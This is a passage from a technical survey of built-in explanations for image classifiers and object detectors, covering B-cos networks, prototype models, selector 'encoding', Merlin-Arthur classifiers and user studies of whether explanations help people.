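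*Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a method that reveals pixels, starting with the hottest, until the detection returns, while all other pixels are set to a fixed value. The result is certain for that one altered image, but a different fill colour could change it. The search also relies on sufficient pixels remaining sufficient as more of the image is revealed, which may not happen. In the VPS experiments, revealing the rest of an image often spoiled a correct detection.

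## What can be guaranteed about explanations trained with the detector

Kelly and colleagues had to run a finished detector many times to find out which pixels were enough for a detection. A designer who builds the explanation into the detector can guarantee some properties before training starts. In the 2017 version of the interpretable R-CNN, for example, the class score is the average of the scores of the parts in the parse tree. This structural guarantee holds for every image because the detector has no other way to compute a class score, and anyone can check it by reading the architecture alone.

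A loss such as EIVE's makes a query's attention likely to fall inside the box on images like those in the training set, but the architecture doesn't enforce this. Engineers can get a statistical guarantee by testing the property on new images. If it holds on all of 300 test images, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, because a failure rate of 1% would produce 300 successes in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). The guarantee covers only images from the same source as the test images, so a car maker that tests in California can't rely on it for winter driving in Finland. Like conformal prediction, testing requires known correct answers, so engineers can certify where attention falls but not whether a map is faithful.

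### How far the guarantee reaches in a prototype layer

Elhadri and colleagues compare the last layer of a prototype classifier to a scoring sheet. A user who had all the similarities and weights could recompute the class score by hand. But users usually get only the few strongest similarities, which may not be enough to determine the class.

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy ProtoPNet that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The prototypes' names are only for the reader's convenience.

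| Prototype | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 | Weight for "emperor" | Weight for "royal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crests | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Image 1 scores 47 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal". Image 2 scores 137 for "emperor" and 115 for "royal", so the model labels it an emperor penguin. An explanation that lists only the strongest prototype would be "royal beak, 8" for both images, although the predictions differ.

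Listing the two strongest prototypes solves the problem for image 1. The explanation is then "royal beak, 8; emperor neck patch, 3", which implies that every other similarity is at most 3. In the worst case for "royal", the emperor beak and the belly both have a similarity of 3 and the crests have 0 (ProtoPNet's similarities can't be negative). Even then, "royal" scores 95 and "emperor" scores 81, so every image that fits this explanation gets the label "royal penguin". The second entry is evidence for the wrong species, but the guarantee depends on it because it limits how strong the remaining evidence can be.

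Soria and colleagues compute sufficient explanations of this kind without a solver, using the distances between prototypes, which are known after training. If a feature vector lies 1 unit from the royal-beak prototype, and that prototype lies 5 units from the emperor-beak prototype, the vector must lie between 4 and 6 units from the emperor-beak prototype. One listed similarity therefore limits many others, which in turn limits the class scores. *Beyond L₂* (2026) extends the approach to newer prototype networks that differ from ProtoPNet's original design.

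These proofs start from the feature vectors, so they don't cover the deep layers that produce those vectors. The explanation "Royal beak, 8" guarantees that one vector lies close to a stored vector, but not that the image contains a beak there. When Hoffmann and colleagues used invisible noise to move a head prototype to a bird's stomach, the class score was still exactly the weighted sum of the similarities, so the structural guarantee held but didn't help the user.

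Displaying the explanation can also break the guarantee. The detector in *PIEDet* rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, so if an image contains no boat and the averaged boat scores run from 0.01 to 0.03, the boat map still has a spot with a value of 1.

### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, extend an exact account of the class score all the way down to the pixels. An ordinary unit in a network multiplies its input x by its weights w and adds up the results. A B-cos unit first rescales the weights to length 1, written ŵ, and then shrinks the output when the input and the weights point in different directions:

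B-cos(x; w) = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

With B = 1, this is an ordinary linear unit with weights of length 1. For any particular image, the cosine is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers together gives

f(x) = W(x) x

A pixel's contribution to a class is its value times its weight in that class's row of W(x). These contributions add up exactly to the network's output for the class. A black pixel would normally have a value of zero and could never contribute, so Böhle and colleagues also give the network an inverted copy of each colour channel.

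For example, a single unit with B = 2 might have weights of 0.8 and 0.6 and receive inputs of 3 from a boat's hull and 4 from the water. The weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine between the weights and inputs is 0.96, so the output is 0.96 × 4.8 = 4.61. W(x) is 0.96 × (0.8, 0.6), so the hull and the water each contribute 2.30 to the output.

However, hiding the water lowers the output by 2.69, to 1.92, rather than by 2.30, because the cosine also falls, from 0.96 to 0.8. The contributions were exact only for the original image, because W(x) changes whenever the image does.

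As with complete attributions, exactness alone is easy to achieve. Any function can take the form f(x) = W(x)x by setting

W(x) = f(x) · xᵀ/‖x‖²

This gives each pixel a share of the score proportional to the square of its brightness, whatever the network relies on. Böhle and colleagues point out that many ordinary networks also have an exact linear summary for each image, but that it is usually hard to interpret.

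B-cos networks improve on this by encouraging the weights to align with patterns in the images. A unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and reaches that limit only when the input and the weights point in the same direction. When the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, a unit produces 80% of its maximum with B = 1, 64% with B = 2 and 57% with B = 2.5. Training the network to give high scores to the right class therefore aligns the weights with patterns that occur in that class. The weights come to resemble a recognisable object through this training, whereas the network's structure guarantees the exact sum.

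Alignment can favour typical parts over distinguishing ones. In a toy problem with two classes, Böhle and colleagues found that the best weights for a linear classifier depended on both classes, whereas with a large B the best weights pointed towards the class's own examples regardless of the other class. A bicycle map might then include the wheels even when the other class is a motorbike. Böhle and colleagues address this for uncertain predictions by subtracting one class's map from the other's, and the resulting map adds up exactly to the difference between the two outputs.

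The loss in accuracy is small. On ImageNet, replacing the ordinary units lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 71.7% for ResNet-34 and from 77.3% to 75.4% for InceptionNet, but raised it from 69.0% to 69.6% for VGG-11. DenseNet-121 lost 1.1 points, which longer training recovered. Training and inference took up to 60% longer. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) later reported an accuracy of 80.2%.

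Böhle and colleagues tested the maps by arranging nine images of different classes in a 3 by 3 grid and measuring how much of the positive contribution to each class fell on the right image. The B-cos maps scored close to the maximum and higher than every post-hoc method they tried on the same networks. This is a better test than the energy score for a single object, because a map that ignores the class would score only about one ninth. But the water around a boat is in the same cell as the boat, so the test can't show whether the network relies on the hull or the water.

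An exact map can also be hard to read. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) traces a grid pattern in B-cos maps to layers that shrink the feature map by keeping only every second or third position. The grid faithfully reflects the computation, but a radiologist would have to ignore it to find the evidence.

### B-cos detectors

As of late 2026, there is little work on B-cos detectors beyond a student project. In *Interpreting Object Detection using B-cos*, Bravo and Alcibar-Zubillaga replaced all the convolutional layers of a YOLO detector with B-cos layers and trained it on fruit images. They show explanation maps for a banana and an orange but report no mAP, so it's unclear how well the detector works.

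The method suits detection in principle. Every output of the network has its own row of W(x), so each candidate box would get its own map for the class score and one for each raw coordinate. The maps would be instance-specific without an extra loss term. They wouldn't explain why non-maximum suppression deleted a neighbouring box.

Detectors normally use biases, but a bias inside the network adds something to the score that doesn't come from any pixel, so the pixel contributions no longer add up to the whole output. In a classifier that Bravo and Alcibar-Zubillaga tested on CIFAR-10, biases raised accuracy from 81.9% to 83.1% but made the maps look washed out.

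B-cos layers could also help prototype models, whose guarantee doesn't cover how the feature vectors are computed. *COMIX* (2025) combines B-cos networks with prototypes, so the features compared with the prototypes also have an exact linear summary.

### Making the weights stable

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a similar formula:

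f(x) = θ(x) · h(x)

Here h(x) holds the values of a few concepts, and θ(x) holds their weights for this particular input. They acknowledge that if θ can be any deep network, the model is no more interpretable than other deep networks. They therefore require the weights to change slowly. Around each input x₀, there must be a neighbourhood and a constant L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

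This is hard to enforce directly, so they add a penalty to the classification loss:

L_θ = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ J(x)‖

J(x) contains the gradients of the concepts. The penalty is zero when the weights correctly predict the effect of a very small change in x. The function f(x) = x² has the required form if the only concept is x and its weight is also x. At x = 3, the weight is 3 and the product is 9, but the slope of f is 6, so the weight predicts half the effect of a small change and the penalty is 3.

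The model's structure guarantees the formula, but stability depends on a training loss. Even perfect stability would hold only for small changes to the input, which may have to be tiny. Like a gradient, it wouldn't cover large changes such as hiding the water.

### When a selector signals the answer

Another way to build in an explanation is to hide most of the image from the classifier. A selector network picks a few pixels or patches, and a predictor network receives only those. The content of the hidden pixels can't reach the predictor directly, which looks like an even stronger guarantee.

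When a selector and a predictor are trained together, the patch the selector reveals may not contain the evidence for the prediction. For example, the selector could learn to reveal the top-left patch of every cat picture and the bottom-right patch of every dog picture. The predictor could then classify every picture correctly from the patch's position, even if the patches show only carpet, because the selector has already used the whole image to tell cats from dogs.

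In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) call this encoding and prove that a common training objective rewards it. The objective trains the selector and the predictor together and penalises the number of features shown. If the image fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal solution shows at most one feature per image. A handwritten digit image has 784 pixels, so the choice of one pixel can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. A detector that reveals one cell of a 7 by 7 grid has 49 possible signals, too few for COCO's 80 classes, but revealing two cells gives it 1,176.

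Their remedy is to keep the predictor from learning the code. EVAL-X, their evaluation method, trains a separate predictor on images in which each feature is hidden at random with probability 0.5, then tests it on the selector's choices. Because the training masks did not depend on the class, this predictor can use only the values of the visible pixels. REAL-X, their explanation method, uses the same kind of predictor while training the selector. The table gives accuracy on handwritten digits. L2X and INVASE are earlier joint methods, and BASE-X is a control that copies REAL-X's optimisation but trains both networks jointly.

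| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's pixels gave an independent predictor almost no information, since its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Jethani and colleagues also had two radiologists rank the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

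Retraining a predictor on the selector's masked images doesn't expose the problem, because the new predictor can learn the code. Some researchers recommend retraining because it avoids testing a model on unfamiliar inputs.

Joint training can also leave a feature out of the explanation even though it determines which other features matter. For example, a car detector might rely on headlights at night and on outlines by day. A selector could show only the headlights, and the predictor would infer from this choice that it was night. The explanation would then omit the dark sky, even though it affected the detection. In three synthetic datasets with such a feature, REAL-X always selected it, while the joint methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time.

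Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a general definition. An explanation encodes if knowing which features it selected helps predict the label even after the values of those features are known. In one of their examples, *a*, *b* and *c* are fair coin flips. The label matches *a* 90% of the time if *c* is 1, and matches *b* 90% of the time if *c* is 0. An explanation shows *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0. The value of *a* alone predicts the label 70% of the time, because it is right 90% of the time in half the cases and 50% in the other half. Also knowing that the explanation selected *a* raises this to 90%, because *a* is selected only when *c* is 1, even though the explanation never shows *c*.

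Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But when the explanation may show only one feature, as in this example, one that encodes can still outscore one that doesn't. They propose another measure, STRIPE-X, which adds a penalty for encoding and ranks explanations that don't encode above those that do.

The 2019 grammar detector meets the conditions for encoding, because the network that assigns values to the parts has access to the whole region and the pattern of zeros for unused parts can carry information. On a 2 by 2 grid, the eight layouts could carry 3 bits, enough to distinguish eight classes. Wu and Song didn't test for this, so we don't know whether their detector does it. An engineer could check by training a separate classifier on randomly chosen layouts and then testing it on the layouts the detector chose.

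### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) adds an opponent that exploits any private code. The names in the title come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier checks evidence from an untrusted prover. Arthur is the classifier. Merlin selects a feature, such as a patch of the image, to help Arthur name the right class, while Morgana, the opponent, selects one to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which of them sent the feature, and it can answer "don't know".

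Suppose pictures of boats and pictures of islands contain sea and sky equally often. Without Morgana, Merlin can send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur will always be right. Morgana exploits this code by sending the sky from a boat picture, which makes Arthur answer "island". Training then pushes Arthur to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to find something that appears only with boats.

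Training combines both aims in one loss for Arthur:

L = (1 − γ) · L_Merlin + γ · L_Morgana

The first term is low when Arthur outputs the right class given Merlin's feature. The second is low when Arthur outputs either the right class or "don't know" given Morgana's feature. Wäldchen and colleagues set γ above 0.5 to give the second term more weight.

After training, anyone can measure two error rates on test images. The completeness error ε_c is the share of images for which Arthur fails to give the right answer from Merlin's features. The soundness error ε_s is the share for which Morgana succeeds. Each error rate is calculated separately for the two classes, and the higher value is used.

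The theorem turns these rates into a bound on how informative Merlin's features are. The precision of a feature is the probability that an image containing it belongs to the same class as the image it came from. (This is not the average precision used to score detectors.) Averaged over images, it is at least

1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B)

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one, and has nothing to do with the B in B-cos. The other two quantities, κ and α, express the theorem's main assumptions. These are some values of the bound for classes of equal size:

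| Merlin's failures, ε_c | Morgana's successes, ε_s | κ/α | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 1 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 5% | 6 | 0.71 |
| 5% | 1% | 6 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 5% | 20 | 0.44 |

When two classes are equally common, an uninformative feature has a precision of 0.5, so the last row gives no guarantee. In the first row, the features provide on average at least 0.53 bits of the 1 bit needed to identify the class.

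### The assumptions behind the bound

α compares how often Morgana succeeds with how often Merlin does, on images where a suitable feature exists. If Morgana's search is half as good as Merlin's, α is 0.5 and κ/α doubles. This matters for an audit, because a company could pair a strong Merlin with a weak Morgana and report excellent soundness. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that auditors use their own Morgana, which would have to be about as powerful as the company's Merlin.

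κ, the asymmetric feature correlation, covers a stranger problem. Imagine seven images in each of two classes. The first class has six images with one fruit each, all different, and one image with six different fish. The second class has six images with one of those fish each, and one image with all six fruits. Merlin shows a fruit for the first class and a fish for the second, which works for six images out of seven. Morgana can fool Arthur only on the two crowded images. Yet every single fruit appears in exactly one image of each class, so its precision is 0.5 and it carries no information. Here κ is 6, and the bound correctly falls to 0.36.

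Nobody can yet check whether κ is small for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ can't exceed the number of features in an image, but this limit can be very large. If the features are patches of a fixed size, there are roughly as many features as pixels, and if any set of pixels can be a feature, there are exponentially more. They conjecture that a large κ would be hard for Merlin to exploit.

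The bound also applies to precision averaged over images. If precision averages 0.9, the bound guarantees only that at least half of the images get a feature with a precision above 0.8.

### Testing Merlin and Morgana

The first experiment tested whether the system could hide discrimination. Wäldchen and colleagues used census data with 12 features per person and trained the system to accept only men. Merlin could show one feature and was penalised for showing "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin learned to show "education" for men and "hours per week" for women, so Arthur could still discriminate well using features that looked harmless. With Morgana, Merlin showed "sex" despite a moderate penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, and the discrimination stopped.

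They had removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the data first. Otherwise, Merlin could have used these features to communicate a person's sex, since they are correlated with it. The guarantee therefore rules out codes that Merlin and Arthur invent, but not the use of correlations that exist in the data. If boats nearly always appear on water and cars don't, Merlin can show Arthur the water to indicate a boat. This explanation would still be useful to the engineer, because it would show what the classifier relied on.

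The second experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, such as 2 and 4. For small features, Wäldchen and colleagues could estimate the true precision by finding other digits that contained the same pixels. The bound was always below this estimate, as expected if κ and α are moderate. It was close for larger features but far too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits.

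The theorem covers only two classes, and none of the experiments involved a detector. A pedestrian detector has two classes, since each region proposal contains either a pedestrian or background, but the imbalance between them can make the guarantee too weak to be useful. If 99% of proposals are background, an uninformative feature already has an average precision of 0.98, while error rates of 5% guarantee only about 0.90. Engineers would have to balance the two classes first or achieve error rates well below 1%.

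### Comparing the approaches

The table applies the distinction between structure and training to approaches used or proposed for detectors. An entry in the third column becomes a statistical guarantee only after someone measures it on fresh images.

| Approach | Holds by construction | Holds on average | Not assured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-map losses | Nothing, because the loss doesn't restrict what the detector can compute | Heat or attention falls on the object, or maps of different objects differ | That the detector relies on the highlighted places |
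| Grammars of parts | The final layers use only the chosen parts; in the 2017 version, the class score is the average of the part scores | Accuracy close to that of the ordinary detector | That a part's features come from its rectangle, that the layout carries no code, or that the parts distinguish the class |
| Prototypes | The class score is a fixed function of the matches with the prototypes | Prototypes respond to their own class more than to others | That a match reflects what a person would call similar, or comes from the patch shown |
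| Concept bottlenecks | The class depends only on the concept values | Concept values agree with the labels | That a value comes from the named part, or carries no extra information about the class |
| Post-hoc methods | The detector is unchanged; for some methods, the contributions add up to the score | Hiding the highlighted places lowers the score more than hiding random ones | That the map is right for a particular detection, unless someone tests it |

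## Whether people understand and can use the explanations

A guarantee about how a detector combines its parts or prototypes helps an engineer only if the engineer can understand those parts or prototypes. Studies with human participants have looked at whether people prefer an explanation, whether they can use it to predict or check the model's output, and whether it helps them make better decisions. Most of these studies concern classifiers.

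### Which explanations people prefer

Zhao and Chan asked 40 people to rank heat maps for 120 objects that a detector had found correctly in COCO photographs. Each person ranked four maps for each of 30 objects by how reasonably they explained the detection. Of the 1,200 rankings, 53.8% put ODAM first and 35.1% put D-RISE first. D-RISE came last in 17.9% of rankings, compared with 1.9% for ODAM.

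The participants could not know how the detector had found each object, so they could judge only whether a map looked plausible. If they had ranked maps for the boat detector that relies on water, they would probably have preferred the false map that highlights the hull. The maps also came from an ordinary detector, so the ranking is not evidence about Odam-Train.

In a second test, participants compared ODAM maps from two versions of FCOS, with mAP of 36.6 and 42.3 (presumably the averaged COCO measure). They found the better detector's map more trustworthy in 38.2% of responses and the weaker detector's in 28.6%. The maps were therefore only a weak indication of which detector was better.

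Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*, used an augmented-reality headset to overlay a YOLO detector's heat maps on real objects in a room. Sixteen people with AI experience used the headset to investigate why a detector made mistakes with groceries, and also looked at ordinary heat maps on prerecorded images. Thirteen preferred the headset maps, although these took more effort to use. Trust in the detector didn't differ significantly between the two displays.

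One participant trusted the detector less after finding more of its problems, which may well have been the right reaction. Another concluded that the detector responded to round objects. Stanescu and colleagues did not test whether such conclusions were correct, for example by showing the detector a square packet of salt.

Other recent studies also rely on ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether each heat map gave them enough information to understand a classifier's decision and whether it made them trust the result. In *ProtoSSL* (2026), participants judge whether a prototype heart trace convincingly matches a patient's. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a single radiologist found ProtoPNet's explanations satisfying for 89% of the masses it classified as malignant but only 50% of those it classified as benign.

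People say they would accept a less accurate model if it explained its predictions. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran 19 studies of image classifiers with 50 participants each. On average, participants said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving. But they often couldn't use the explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

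### Predicting and checking the output

*Grad-CAM* (2016) included an early test of whether people could read a heat map. Forty-three online workers looked at maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and named the kind that each map explained. They were right 61% of the time when Grad-CAM was combined with guided backpropagation, and 44% with guided backpropagation alone.

Zhao and Chan adapted this idea to crowds. Participants saw a photograph from CrowdHuman with a heat map and drew a box around the person they thought the detector had found. Ten people tested each method on 150 images in total. A marker judged their boxes without knowing which method had produced the map.

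| Heat map | Correct person | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 14.2% | 1.7 |
| D-RISE | 60.7% | 2.4 |
| ODAM | 94.0% | 4.6 |
| ODAM with Odam-Train | 94.7% | 4.8 |

ODAM has a large advantage over D-RISE, while Odam-Train's advantage over plain ODAM is one more correct image out of 150. The share of answers given with the highest confidence rose much more, from 71% to 84%.

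This test measures whether a map is specific to one instance, which matters in a crowd. But a map with a single hot pixel at the centre of the predicted box would probably have done very well, as in the pointing game. Participants did not have to work out why the detector found the person or whether the detection was correct.

Kim and colleagues tested that more directly with photographs of birds. Participants saw four possible predictions for a photograph, each with its explanation but without the name of the species, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the classifier's top prediction was right, participants succeeded 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, and 33.8% with ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. When the classifier was wrong, and participants most needed help, success with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%,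 barely better than guessing.

Localisation scores were a poor guide to how useful a map was. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and how well its Grad-CAM map localised the object. In a version of the study with everyday objects, telling participants the correct label slightly lowered their success. Kim and colleagues suggest that the label may have led people to choose the map that best covered the named object, even when another map belonged to the right prediction.

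A bad map can also be worse than none. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied five examples of a classifier's behaviour and then predicted its output on seven new images. Those who saw maps that marked visually striking places but were unrelated to the classifier predicted its output less well than those who saw no maps.

### Reading prototypes

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) uses separate tests to assess how well people understand prototypes. Online workers judged whether a prototype marked a sensible part of the animal or car, and whether it resembled the part of the photograph it matched. They then used a list of the model's ten strongest prototypes to guess which class it had chosen.

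| Classifier | Sensible prototypes | Matches that look similar | Model's class guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

People could predict ProtoPNet's output 96% of the time even though most of its matches didn't look alike to them, probably because the list gave a class number and a relative score for each prototype. A participant could choose the number that appeared most often near the top without looking at the birds. Davoodi and colleagues criticise Kim and colleagues for hiding the scores, because the model uses them. Showing the scores makes the final sum easy to follow, but it doesn't help people understand why the network gives two patches a high similarity score.

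The guessing test also left out images for which the ten strongest prototypes didn't reproduce the model's decision. For ProtoPool on bird photographs, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39%.

Davoodi and colleagues found another reason why matches can look wrong. TesNet could distinguish seven groups of cats, dogs and their relatives with about 88% accuracy using one prototype per group, although the matches looked very dissimilar. An image is classified correctly if it is closer to the right prototype than to the others. If a photograph lies 4 units from the fox prototype and 5 from the wolf prototype, the model can choose "fox" even though the animal doesn't closely resemble either one. The user judges how close one match is, but the prediction depends on the difference between the two distances.

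### Confirmation bias

People tend to read an explanation as support for the answer that comes with it. Kim and colleagues measured this by showing participants one prediction at a time, with its explanation, and asking whether they thought it was correct. These are the results for birds:

| Explanation | Believed when the prediction was right | Believed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
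| BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Suppose a classifier is right on 800 of 1,000 photographs. With Grad-CAM, a user who behaved like these participants would believe about 579 of the right predictions and 134 of the wrong ones. Of the predictions the user believed, 81% would be right, compared with 80% of all predictions. With ProtoPNet, 85% would be right. So a convincing explanation would be weak evidence that the prediction was right.

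These figures show that the explanations for wrong predictions usually looked good enough to accept. They don't show how much the explanations raised belief, because there was no group without explanations. Participants without bird expertise or species names had little besides the explanations to judge by. Participants also rated their own understanding of the methods lower after seeing their results, which suggests they had overestimated it.

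The way a prototype is drawn can make this worse. Davoodi and colleagues show a ProtoPNet prototype whose heat lies on the background, but the rectangle drawn around that heat also includes part of the object. A viewer would naturally assume the object mattered. Elhadri and colleagues also warn that rectangles covering several things invite confirmation bias.

Results from clinical studies are more mixed. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes 11 studies in which clinicians' trust broadly matched what the AI could do, but three of them reported problems such as over-reliance or confirmation bias, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short. In one study that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect advice, however, explanations helped clinicians accept the correct advice and reject the incorrect advice.

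### Prototypes that users can adjust

If a prototype confuses its users, they can help to change it. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, developed YoursProtoP for prototypes that mix two things, such as a bird's head and its wing. It builds on the classifier PIP-Net and works in three steps:

1. The system copies the mixed prototype, together with its weights for each class.
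2. The user sorts the patches that activate it into "Concept A", "Concept B" and "Something Else".
3. Training adjusts only the two copies, so that one responds to A and the other to B. A final short step adjusts their class weights.

For a patch of type A, the loss is −log p_A, where p_A is the first copy's share of the activation. Raising that share from 0.4 to 0.9 lowers the loss from 0.92 to 0.11. Because the shares of all prototypes add up to 1, a larger share for the first copy also leaves less for the second.

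Michalski and colleagues tested the system with 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets (birds, cars and pets). An algorithm picked the ten prototypes per dataset that seemed most mixed, and participants agreed that 71% to 92% of them were mixed. After the split, participants rated 80% to 88% of the results as more consistent. The task took six to ten minutes on average.

These ratings came from the same people who had sorted the patches, and no comparison group rated a random split. On pets, participants agreed with one another about the sorting only 50% of the time, so a prototype that is clear to one user may still confuse another. Accuracy on birds stayed at 84.3% after ten automatic splits, but on a synthetic dataset it fell as the number of splits grew. Michalski and colleagues did not test whether users could predict the model better afterwards, or whether the new prototypes distinguished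 a class from competing classes.

Elhadri and colleagues describe other ways to use feedback. In one, people remove prototypes that respond to the background. In another, a reward model learns which prototypes people prefer, and the system uses that model to select and retrain prototypes. Removing a background prototype corrects a specific fault, but rewarding what people prefer is riskier because it could also make the explanations of wrong predictions more convincing.

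### Whether people decide better

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measured decisions directly in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and a doctor training in obstetrics estimated foetal age from 65 ultrasound images. They did this first on their own, then with a prototype model's predictions, and finally with its explanations as well.

| | Alone | With predictions | With explanations too |
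|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the model's answer:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

A clinician who first says 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and settles on 213 has a weight of 13/20 = 0.65.

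The predictions clearly helped participants. The explanations raised confidence slightly, but neither the further drop in error nor the change in reliance on the model was statistically significant. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the small improvement.

The effect of the explanations varied widely between clinicians. Some did worse with explanations than with predictions alone, and nothing that Nicolson and colleagues knew about them beforehand, such as their experience, predicted who would benefit. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped did tend to improve. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its answers. In such a case, an explanation is useful if it shows clinicians which answers not to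 copy.

The survey *Deep Prototype Learning* found only one other user study of prototype explanations in medical imaging, with one medical student and one non-expert. It recommends testing both whether removing a prototype changes the prediction and whether clinicians make better decisions with the explanation, since a faithful prototype can still be unhelpful to them. None of the studies it surveyed covers all five levels of testing it proposes.

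Hardly anyone has tested whether explanations from jointly trained detectors help people make better decisions. Odam-Train was tested with people on crowd scenes, but that test covered how well they could read the explanation map. The evidence for EIVE's training loss, PIEDet, ProtoP-OD and the parse trees includes no tests with people.

A suitable experiment would give reviewers a mixture of right and wrong detections to accept or reject. One group would see only the box, label and score, another would also see the detector's explanation, and a third would instead see an explanation from a different detection. Suppose 70 of 100 detections are right. Without explanations, reviewers accept 95% of the right detections and 60% of the wrong ones, making about 22 mistakes. With explanations, they accept 97% of the right ones and 75% of the wrong ones, making about 25. Reviewers might well prefer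 having the explanations and feel more confident even though they make more mistakes.
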